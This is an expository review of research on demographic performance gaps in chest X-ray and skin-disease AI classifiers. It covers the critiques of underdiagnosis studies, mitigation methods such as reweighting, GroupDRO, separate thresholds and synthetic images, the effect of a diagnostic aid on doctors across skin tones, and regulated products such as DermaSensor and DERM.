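Better statistics would not show what causes the gaps. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the 2021 study could not distinguish a biased model from biased data.

Part of their argument is that some groups are ill more often than others. In CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40. Suppose an X-ray has an ambiguous pattern that is four times as common in healthy people as in sick people. By Bayes' rule,

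odds of being healthy = odds in the group × 4

This makes the chance of being healthy 23% for the older White woman and 52% for the younger Black woman. A model that estimates both chances correctly and labels patients healthy when the chance is above 50% will clear only the younger woman. It will therefore tend to miss more disease in groups where disease is less common, even if every label is right and every group has plenty of examples.

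Wrong labels can also distort the test for bias. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so if doctors had underdiagnosed Black patients, both sets would contain the same kinds of errors. A model that reproduced those errors would look fair because it matched the test labels, and one that detected the missed disease would look biased.

The labels are also unreliable because software extracted them from the text of radiologists' reports. When researchers compared CheXpert's "no finding" labels with radiologists' own, the software had an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Bernhardt and colleagues claim only that this kind of test can't show whether the models are fair.

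Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* that other differences between the groups could explain the results. Age, for example, could explain some of the differences between insurance groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found that 81% of the X-rays of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, were of people aged 60 or over, compared with only 28% for Medicaid. When they compared patients of similar age, most of the differences between insurance groups were no longer significant. The 2021 study left out Medicare because of this age difference, but age may still have affected its result for Medicaid.

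Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both objections in the same journal. They had already warned in their 2021 paper that the labels might contain doctors' biases, and *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper by largely the same team, had described them as "silver" labels at best. They had also argued in the 2021 paper that unequal underdiagnosis matters even if differences in disease rates cause it. This seems right for patients, since a sick woman whom the software clears is no better off if her illness is rare among people like her. But the cause matters for the remedy, because a hospital can change a threshold in an afternoon, while correcting doctors' missed diagnoses would mean labelling the images again.

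Two members of the 2021 team later helped check the labels for *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022). A radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of the labels were right. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for the oldest patients.

This is some evidence that the labelling software does not cause the race and sex gaps, but it is far from conclusive. The radiologist saw only the reports, so could not have found disease that the original doctors missed. The check also covered only images labelled "no finding", whereas the underdiagnosis rate is calculated from images labelled as showing disease.

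### One threshold for everyone

Zhang and colleagues also found that, at a fixed threshold, their model wrongly cleared more sick Black patients than sick White patients in the Boston data, but its AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups. AUROC depends only on how well a model ranks sick patients against healthy ones, not on the threshold. If a model gives one group lower disease scores but ranks its members just as well, a shared threshold will produce more misses and fewer false alarms in that group.

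Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this is the usual pattern. They paired each of nine existing image networks with each of 13 chest findings to make 117 models, and each model used one threshold for all patients. They compared race groups within each of the two hospitals that recorded race.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
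| Models with a significant race gap in miss rate | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race gap in false-alarm rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false alarms per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |

When the researchers pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC. None had a significant gap within either hospital, so the pooled result probably reflects differences between the hospitals.

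Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more misses. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms on 13% of images without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. They missed 50% of real findings in Hispanic patients and 30% in White patients. Lower scores for Hispanic patients would produce this pattern. Score differences between groups could also explain the pattern interpreted as selective underdiagnosis in the 2021 study. The model may distinguish X-rays with and without a finding about as accurately in the underdiagnosed groups as in others, but use a threshold poorly suited to them.

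The finding of no gap in AUROC does not rule out a moderate difference in how well the models read different groups' X-rays. In Boston, the typical gap was 0.060, and only a gap of about 0.082 or more could have been distinguished from chance. When the researchers added enough noise to one group's scores to create a gap of about 0.078, their test detected it only 64% of the time.

Unequal numbers of training images do not seem to be the main cause of the false-alarm gaps. The researchers trained some networks on equal numbers of images from each racial category and others on the hospital's natural mix. The median gap was 9.6 points with the balanced images and 8.9 with the natural mix. It was 9.3 points even for a network with random, untrained settings. However, every model's final step, which turns the network's output into a diagnosis, was trained on the ordinary labelled images, so skewed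 labels could still have had an effect there.

For age, by contrast, AUROC differed significantly between groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so changing the threshold could not fully close those gaps. Some of the difference may be unavoidable, because older patients often have several conditions at once, which makes their X-rays harder to read. For race, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, though they did not test whether changing it would help.

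### Products in hospitals

All of these results come from research models run on stored images. It is much harder to tell whether products on the market have the same gaps, partly because makers rarely publish results by subgroup. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that several had found worse results for Black and Hispanic patients. The review is poor evidence about products, however. Its criteria excluded tools that the US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared for sale, yet the 27 studies include the 2021 study, which tested the researchers' own models, and a study of waiting times in children's emergency care.

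None of these chest X-ray studies could have traced an injury to the gaps, because no doctor acted on the models' outputs and the researchers did not follow what happened to the patients.

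## Attempts to repair the chest X-ray models

Researchers have tried to close the gaps between patient groups in chest X-ray models with many methods, including reweighting the training images and generating artificial ones. Several of these repairs work well on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data but are much less dependable at other hospitals. Some narrow the gaps only by making the model perform worse.

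### Changing the goal of training

Ordinary training minimises R = Σ p_g × R_g, so a subgroup's error counts in proportion to its share of the images. The simplest repair is to give every subgroup the same weight. With G subgroups, the quantity to minimise becomes

R_balanced = (1/G) × Σ R_g

A developer can make each group count equally in training by reweighting, which multiplies each example's error by 1/(G × p_g), where G is the number of groups and p_g is the group's share of the data, or by resampling, which uses images from small groups more often. In the earlier example, group A supplied 90% of the data and group B 10%, and an adjustment lowered A's error by one point but raised B's by eight. With equal weights, the average error changes by (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × 8) = +3.5 points, so training no longer makes the adjustment. Neither technique adds information about group B, because the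 same few images simply count for more, and the model may memorise them.

A stricter approach ignores the average and works on whichever subgroup has the highest error. If h is a candidate model, the aim is to find

min over h of max over g of R_g(h)

This is called minimax fairness. GroupDRO, a common method of pursuing it, keeps a weight q_g for each subgroup and updates it after every batch of images:

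new q_g ∝ q_g × e^(η × R_g)

Here η sets how fast the weights change, and ∝ means the computer rescales the weights to add up to 1. A subgroup with a high error quickly gains weight and dominates training until its error falls.

Adversarial training tries to remove demographic information from the model, so that the model cannot use it as a shortcut. An X-ray network has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final step that turns those numbers into a diagnosis. The developer adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to guess the patient's group from the same list. The encoder is then adjusted to minimise

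L_disease − λ × L_group

where L_disease is the error in the diagnosis, L_group is the adversary's error, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. The adversary meanwhile trains to lower L_group. If all goes well, the list ends up containing little about age, sex or race. DANN is a well-known version of this method.

Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods, including balancing, GroupDRO and an adversarial method, on the Boston and Stanford images. None of the more elaborate methods did better than plain balancing for the worst-served subgroup.

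### Levelling down

The gap in a model's performance between groups can shrink without benefiting anyone. Suppose a model finds 90% of collapsed lungs in men and 80% in women. A developer could close the gap by making the model miss another 10% of the men's cases, which would not help any women. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They accept that helping one group may sometimes disadvantage another, but they object to losses that help nobody. They blame the habit of measuring fairness only as a difference between groups, because harm to the better-served group then counts as progress.

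Zhang and colleagues found levelling down in chest X-ray models. They tested three methods that penalise a model during training if its scores differ between groups of equally sick or equally healthy patients. A heavy enough penalty eliminated the gaps between ethnic groups in both misses and false alarms. But no group did better overall, because where a group's misses fell, its false alarms rose. Once the groups were equal, AUROC had dropped substantially and the scores were badly calibrated.

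Mittelstadt and his co-authors suggest setting a minimum standard instead. A developer would look for the model with the lowest overall error for which

FNR_g ≤ c for every subgroup g

where FNR_g is the subgroup's miss rate and c is the highest miss rate that anyone should have to accept. Making the model worse for men would do nothing to meet this standard for women. A limit on misses is not enough by itself, however, because a developer can always meet it by lowering the threshold and raising more false alarms. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) makes a simpler recommendation, which is to publish each group's actual results alongside the gap. Readers could then see whether the gap closed from above or below.

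### Separate thresholds, and what they cannot equalise

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and gives each subgroup its own threshold t_g, chosen so that

P(score < t_g | sick, group g)

is the same for every group. This seems promising if the race gaps come mainly from the threshold, as Lotfinia and colleagues suspect.

Setting a separate threshold for each race to equalise errors would require the hospital to record each patient's race and use it in the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues warn that such thresholds are unlikely to match those in clinical guidelines. If the scores are accurate estimates of risk, two patients with the same chance of disease could get different decisions because of their race.

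Separate thresholds also cannot make every kind of error equal. Let p be the disease rate in a group, PPV the share of flagged patients who are really sick, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false-alarm rate. Simple counting gives

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Suppose a hospital wants a flag to mean the same thing in two groups, with half of flagged patients really sick (PPV = 0.5), and also wants to miss 20% of sick patients in each (FNR = 0.2). The disease rate is 10% in one group and 20% in the other. For every 1,000 patients in each group, the numbers have to be:

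| | Disease rate 10% | Disease rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 200 |
| Sick patients flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 800 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 160 |
| False-alarm rate | 8.9% | 20% |

Healthy people in the second group get more than twice as many false alarms. Even with better training data, the hospital could equalise the false alarms only by letting the groups differ in their miss rate or in the share of flagged people who have the disease. The conflict disappears if the disease rates are the same or the model never raises a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues cite a related proof that an imperfect model cannot both be calibrated within each group and have equal error rates when disease rates differ.

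Disease rates differ in the real collections. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) counted enlarged hearts in 18.3% of Stanford's images of Black patients and 11.5% of its images of White patients. Some gap between the groups is unavoidable, so someone has to decide which kind of error matters most.

### Moving a repaired model to another hospital

Yuzhe Yang and four co-authors gave these repairs a harder test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images, covering every combination of:

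- four labels (no finding, enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung)
- four traits (age, sex, race, and sex and race together)
- six training methods, including ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO and DANN
- 12 settings for each method, with three random starting points

They then tested the networks on other Boston patients and on five outside collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

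In Boston, the miss rate for enlarged hearts under ordinary training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Training with GroupDRO or DANN closed this gap and kept a similar AUROC.

The 2024 experiment, which shared two researchers with the earlier study, seems to contradict its evidence of levelling down. This may be because the experiment judged the repairs mainly by gaps in missed disease, whereas the earlier penalties aimed to equalise false alarms as well. Shifting one group's scores up or down can equalise misses without changing how well the model ranks patients within that group. The repairs also had drawbacks that AUROC did not measure. Among networks trained to predict "no finding", those with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. When patients were grouped by age, the correlation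 was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

The networks with the best AUROC in Boston also tended to have the best AUROC at the other hospitals, but those with the smallest gaps between groups in Boston often did not have the smallest gaps elsewhere. For each of the 16 pairs of label and trait, the researchers calculated the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap on outside images. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a small gap in Boston reliably meant a small gap elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three were positive but below 0.5. In the other eight, the Boston gap was a reasonable guide. There is less evidence on race than on age and sex, because Stanford's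 was the only outside collection that recorded race.

Moving a model to a new hospital can create a gap between groups because the change affects one group more than another. One network, trained in the ordinary way on Stanford images, missed disease at almost the same rate in women and men there, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. On Boston images, its miss rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

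Developers usually have to choose a model before they see any data from the hospitals that will use it. The researchers compared eight rules for choosing, across 42 combinations of outside collection, label and trait. On average, networks whose internal representation revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race had smaller gaps elsewhere than networks chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Of the training methods, DANN, which removes such information, best preserved its fairness in the outside collections.

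The p-value of 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ that the researchers give for the better selection rule is not credible. They used a rank-sum test, which cannot give a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ for two lists of 42 values. They almost certainly compared bootstrap resamples, as in the CheXzero study. The result may well be right, but it is much less certain than the p-value suggests.

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) also provides some evidence against judging a model by how much demographic information it contains. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues trained several final stages for Rad-DINO, a large pretrained network, on Boston images. Four had the same design but used different layers of the network. Of the four, the one that used only early layers contained the least information about race (an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for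 the late layers), yet it had some of the largest gaps between subgroups.

Both results could be true, because Gupta and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC, while Yang and colleagues concentrated on missed disease. Information about race could shift a group's scores, and so change how often the model misses disease in that group, without changing the group's AUROC. Gupta and colleagues also tested only on Boston images, so their experiment does not show which models would stay fair elsewhere.

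### Synthetic images for scarce groups

If a hospital has few X-rays of young Black women with a collapsed lung, a developer can try to generate some. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise a little at a time. It can take a description to follow, such as the diagnosis and the patient's sex.
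2. They generated images in a chosen mix, for example with equal numbers of men and women for each disease.
3. They trained an ordinary diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

Researchers trained chest X-ray models on 201,055 Stanford images and tested them on 17,723 outside images from the NIH. On the NIH images, synthetic data raised the average AUROC for five conditions by 5.2% and shrank the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7% at Stanford, but the NIH collection does not record race, so nobody knows whether that improvement would carry over.

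These are some of the best results of any repair on outside data, but they may have little to do with correcting for scarce groups. The X-ray generator received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex or race. More varied images of each disease could have helped everyone, and one sex somewhat more than the other. In a separate test on skin photographs, the researchers gave the generator the patient's sex and included only 100 images of the scarcer sex in the training data. The share of high-risk conditions that the model detected in an outside Australian dataset rose by 63.5%.

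In *CIPHER*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether tailoring synthetic chest X-rays to demographic groups adds any benefit over basing them on disease alone. They generated new images for particular groups and also edited real ones, changing the patient's apparent age or race while keeping the disease, or changing the disease while keeping the patient. They trained on 14,138 Stanford images and tested on 8,347 from Boston.

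With targeting, the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served age groups in Boston fell by 0.038, or 35.8%, which implies a drop from about 0.106 to 0.068. The gap between racial groups fell by 0.028, from about 0.064 to 0.036. Average AUROC rose by only 0.001. Targeting therefore seems to make the models fairer, though the evidence so far comes from only one outside hospital.

Synthetic images can't correct wrong labels. If doctors overlooked disease in one group, the generator will learn to produce diseased lungs when prompted for healthy ones from that group. Ktena and colleagues warn that such errors could lead the diagnostic model to make wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and recommend synthetic images only as a supplement to collecting real ones.

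### Retraining part of a model

A hospital that buys a model rarely gets the original training data, so it cannot easily retrain the whole network. Mottez and colleagues instead froze a network and replaced its final step with XGBoost, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the previous ones. They then had to fit only about 20,000 numbers instead of about 8 million. They also used active learning, in which they started with 15,000 labelled images and, in each of ten rounds, added the 2,000 for which the model's predictions were least certain.

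They report that this combination shrank the gaps by sex, age and race more than any other method they tried, on both Stanford images and outside images from Boston. But they measured the gaps with the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common a disease is. Two groups with different disease rates can score differently on it even if the model ranks patients equally well in both.

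Their miss rates for fluid around the lungs in women are easier to interpret:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Black women | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Asian women | 13.6% | 13.9% |

The largest gap fell from 2.3 points to 1.0. Most of the drop came from better results for White and Black women, and a little came from slightly worse results for Asian women, who had the lowest miss rate to begin with. Differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers also describe choosing thresholds that would catch more than 95% of cases, which does not fit with missing about 15% of them.

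In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjust the whole network, but some parts much more than others. They first estimate how much each of the network's parameters contributes to the gap between groups and how much to accuracy. They then train briefly on a dataset that is balanced between the groups and no more than a quarter the size of the original, making the largest changes to the parameters that matter mainly for the gap. They report better fairness and accuracy than nine competing methods on two outside chest X-ray collections.

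Many other repairs have not been tested this way. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) credits Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues with halving the gaps by training on a mixture of three collections, but its own experiments used only the NIH images because computing power was limited. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), which tries to separate signs of disease from demographic information, used Stanford's images. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), Fahad, Sadib and colleagues reviewed 24 imaging studies and found that only three had measured or reduced bias between subgroups, and that testing on outside data was inconsistent.

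### Finding the harmful training examples

If wrong labels cause a gap, it would be better to correct the labels than to work around them. Checking hundreds of thousands of X-rays is expensive, so some researchers use influence functions to estimate which ones to check first. The influence of training example j on test example k is approximately

−∇L_k · H⁻¹ · ∇L_j

L is the model's error on an example, and ∇L describes how that error would change with small changes to the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained model. The score estimates how much the error on k would change if j counted slightly more in training. A positive score means j increases the error on k.

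Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested this by planting false labels. In a collection of handwritten digits, they relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, then averaged each training example's influence over all the test digits the model got wrong. With a suitable cut-off, the scores caught almost 90% of the false labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones.

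The method worked much less well on chest X-rays. The researchers took Stanford images that showed fluid around the lungs and relabelled 20% of them as clear. False labels again tended to have higher scores than correct ones, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. For one misdiagnosed X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels. The researchers regard this as better than chance because 20% of the training labels were false, but at that rate three or more would turn up by chance about a third of the time. One possible cause of the weaker results is that the researchers calculated H for only the network's last layer, since the full network has 11 million numbers.

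*IFFair* (2025) extends the idea by adding up a training example's influence on everyone in a subgroup, then reweighting the examples to narrow the gap. It is a general method, not one specific to X-rays. *Test-fairness deep learning with influence score* (Wu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) uses "influence" in a different sense. Its score identifies features inside a network that reveal which dataset an image came from, so that the developer can switch them off. The researchers tested it on skin photographs.

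Jørgensen and her co-authors only studied how to detect label errors. They did not retrain a model on corrected labels or test one at another hospital, and they planted the errors at random among sick patients instead of concentrating them in one demographic group. Their method also starts from the model's mistakes on test images, so if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, the scores can lead the developer to correctly labeled training images.

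## Skin disease classifiers on dark skin

Skin tone changes how a skin disease looks in a photograph. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, give the example of Lyme disease, whose bullseye rash is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. A classifier trained mainly on images of light skin has few examples of the rash on dark skin to learn from.

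### Why the images were scarce

Researchers built the best-known public archives of skin images, ISIC and HAM10000, to help detect skin cancer, which is less common in people with dark skin. Most public images also come from North America, Western Europe and Australia. Dermatology textbooks underrepresent dark skin too, so developers who took pictures from them could not easily fill the gap.

*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public datasets into a collection of 1,135,082 images. It estimates that 5.8% of the images show the two darkest of six skin types, compared with 43.8% of patients at dermatology visits worldwide. Fewer than 3% of the images came with a recorded skin type, so the researchers used a model to estimate the rest. Public datasets gained more than a million images between 2017 and 2025,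 but the range of diseases shown on dark skin hardly grew.

Private collections could be just as skewed. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes a system whose validation data was skewed in this way: less than 3% of cases were skin type V, and only one was type VI.

These types come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very pale skin that always burns in the sun, to type VI, very dark skin that almost never burns. The scale was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it is a crude measure of colour. The original version used four of the six types for white skin and two for all brown and black skin. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned whether the scale is valid for fairness tests and whether repeated ratings agree. The newer Monk scale has ten shades, but most medical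 studies still use Fitzpatrick types. Studies also group the types differently, so "dark skin" can mean types IV to VI in one study and only V and VI in another.

### A test with biopsy results

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three classifiers on 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied. The collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), was the first public benchmark with biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. It has 207 images of skin types V and VI, 48 of them showing cancer. The researchers matched these with 208 images of types I and II, 49 of them showing cancer, by the patient's age and sex and, where possible, by diagnosis.

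All three classifiers had done well on their developers' own test images but did worse on DDI. The AUROC of ModelDerm, which was available online, fell from 0.93–0.94 to 0.65. DeepDerm, modelled on a well-known earlier classifier, fell from 0.88 to 0.56, and a network trained on HAM10000 fell from 0.92 to 0.67.

The researchers also asked three dermatologists to judge the photographs without seeing the biopsy results, and took the majority vote. The table compares types I and II ("light") with types V and VI ("dark").

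| | AUROC, light | AUROC, dark | Miss rate, light | Miss rate, dark | False-alarm rate, light | False-alarm rate, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 59% | 88% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 31% | 77% | 62% | 32% |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.57 | 98% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 16% | 60% | 40% | 21% |

DeepDerm missed about 15 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 37 of the 48 on dark skin. Its threshold was part of the problem, as with the chest X-rays, because it also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. But a new threshold could not have made DeepDerm accurate on dark skin, where its AUROC was no better than guessing. The HAM10000 network's threshold was so badly placed that the network classified almost everything as benign.

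The two groups also differed in the types of cancer they included. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types such as melanoma, compared with only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The classifiers had trained mostly on common cancers, so the rarer diseases probably explain some of the apparent effect of skin tone. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's AUROC was 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark. DeepDerm (0.64 on light, 0.55 on dark) and the HAM10000 network (0.75 on light, 0.62 on dark) still did worse on dark skin, but these figures are very uncertain because the dark-skin group had only 16 cancers.

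The dermatologists' mistakes matter because many developers get their training labels by asking dermatologists to look at photographs. Such labels would miss a larger share of cancers on dark skin than on light. Even among common diseases, the dermatologists missed 38% of cancers on dark skin and 7% on light. (For all diseases, a passage in the preprint gives their sensitivity as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark, a much smaller gap than in the table above, but the p-value beside it fits only the table's figures.) Labels based on biopsies would avoid these mistakes.

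Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two classifiers they could modify by continuing to train them on 60% of the DDI images. They used 20% of the images to choose the best version and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Average AUROC rose for both skin tones, to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark for DeepDerm, and to 0.74 and 0.77 for the HAM10000 network. The researchers also applied GroupDRO and two other fairness methods to DeepDerm's original training data, but the gap between light and dark skin remained. However, they had set those methods to balance the sources of the images rather than skin tones.

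Fine-tuning on only a few hundred images closed the gap, but each test set had only about ten cancers on dark skin, and all the test images came from the same clinics as the new training data. The chest X-ray repairs often failed at other hospitals, and this experiment could not show whether fine-tuning would do better. Fine-tuning also trained the classifiers on rare cancers and dark skin at the same time, so the improvement cannot be credited to training on dark skin alone.

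### Doctors working with a fair aid

A classifier that is equally accurate on all skin tones can still widen the gap between patients with light and dark skin if doctors use its advice differently for the two groups. Groh and colleagues found this in an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. They used 364 images of 46 skin diseases, mostly inflammatory ones, and counted skin types I to IV as light and types V and VI as dark.

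Each doctor saw a photograph and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The aid then suggested a disease, and the doctor could ignore it, add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis. The researchers had trained the aid on 31,219 varied images. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin. Some doctors saw suggestions from a version in which the researchers had replaced 65% of the wrong answers with right ones.

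Without help, dermatologists included the right disease in their list 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin, although the difference for dermatologists could be due to chance. On the eight main diseases, the ordinary aid raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors.

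For primary-care doctors, however, the aid widened the gap in the accuracy of leading diagnoses between light and dark skin by five points, from about three to roughly eight. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

A simple formula shows how an equally accurate aid can do this. Let b be the doctor's own accuracy, a the chance that the aid is right, and c the chance that a doctor who was wrong adopts a correct suggestion. Then

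accuracy with the aid ≈ b + (1 − b) × a × c

Suppose doctors alone are right 14% of the time on light skin and 11% on dark, and the diagnostic aid is right 57% of the time on both. If doctors who are wrong adopt 20% of its correct suggestions on light skin but only 10% on dark, overall accuracy rises to 24% and 16%, and the gap grows from three points to eight. If they adopted 20% on both, the gap would shrink slightly. Testing the aid alone would not reveal this problem, because the aid is equally accurate on both. The adoption rates here are invented, and the calculation assumes that the aid is right equally often whether or not the doctor is. It also ignores doctors who drop a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, which was rare in the experiment.

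Groh and colleagues propose that primary-care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin and are therefore worse at judging the suggestions. They did not test this directly, but it fits some of their other results. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light, and 67% of all the primary-care doctors in the study said they had not had enough training in diagnosing non-white patients.

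Screen layout also affected accuracy. When the button for making the suggestion the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 12 points less accurate and primary-care doctors' were seven points less accurate.

The results imply that, with the aid, primary-care doctors became more accurate on dark skin too, but the gap widened because they improved more on light skin. The doctors judged each case from a single photograph and treated no patients. In a real clinic, some of their mistakes might be caught later, because they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to say they would refer a patient with dark skin to a dermatologist.

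### Newer models

Recent research still finds a gap, though it looks smaller on average than it did in 2022. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled results from six studies that separated patients by skin type. The AUROC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. That gap of 0.07 is smaller than the gaps of 0.09 to 0.15 on DDI, but DDI compared only the lightest and darkest skin, which would tend to make its gaps larger.

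The differences are bigger for some tasks. Fahad and colleagues cite a test of software that outlines a lesion in a photograph. The software scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline.

There is a growing case that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four newer or newly trained image models. Each model's best and worst skin-type groups on DDI differed by 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on cancers and on benign lesions. The worst group was the lightest skin for one model and the darkest for another. A model trained on cancer images had a much larger drop, from 0.62 on familiar cancers to 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions.

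The skin-tone part of that comparison is weak because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. With so few, the best and worst of three groups would differ by about 0.12 on average even if the model were equally good on all of them. The test therefore provides little evidence of a gap, but it could not have ruled out a serious one. The two drops also come from different tasks, since the DDI task is only to classify whether a lesion is malignant. Still, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* similarly found, using other data, that a model's errors were associated with certain categories of skin condition and not with demographic factors.

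Developers' tests of their own models give mixed results. *DermINO* (2025) reports stable accuracy across all six Fitzpatrick types. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares models by their scores in their worst skin-type group. On one large collection, SkinGPT-R1 did worst on type I, scoring 41.4%, while MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med did worst on type VI, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. On DDI, SkinGPT-R1's worst score was only 7.1%. Its developers present this as a fivefold improvement on LLaVA-Med's 1.4%, but a model that scores so low is of little use to patients in that group, even if it is fairer than other models.

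General-purpose chatbots can now rival dermatologists on some measures, but there is less evidence about how they perform across skin tones. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with dermatologists on 78 cases. Gemini 3 Flash's leading diagnosis matched the consensus of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a third dermatologist. About 18 of the patients reported having type V or VI skin, far too few to measure a gap in performance between skin tones.

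### Products in clinics

In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for primary-care doctors that analyses how a lesion scatters light instead of taking a photograph. Its manufacturer reports that it missed 4.5% of the 224 cancers in a trial, and *Dermasensor device improves skin cancer detection across skin tones* (Boyle, 2023) describes minimal variation between skin types. But the device also flagged 79% of the benign lesions that doctors had biopsied, and a device that flags nearly every lesion will miss few cancers in any group. According to its labelling, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), there is less data on melanoma in patients with skin types IV to VI, and doctors should rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer them.

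In May 2025, the British medical guidance body NICE recommended early use of DERM, a photograph-based system, while its maker, Skin Analytics, gathers more evidence over three years. Hospitals can let DERM work autonomously, but NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* calls for a healthcare professional to review the cases of people with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* states that DERM has performed similarly in these patients so far, but that the number of cases is small. NICE left its recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

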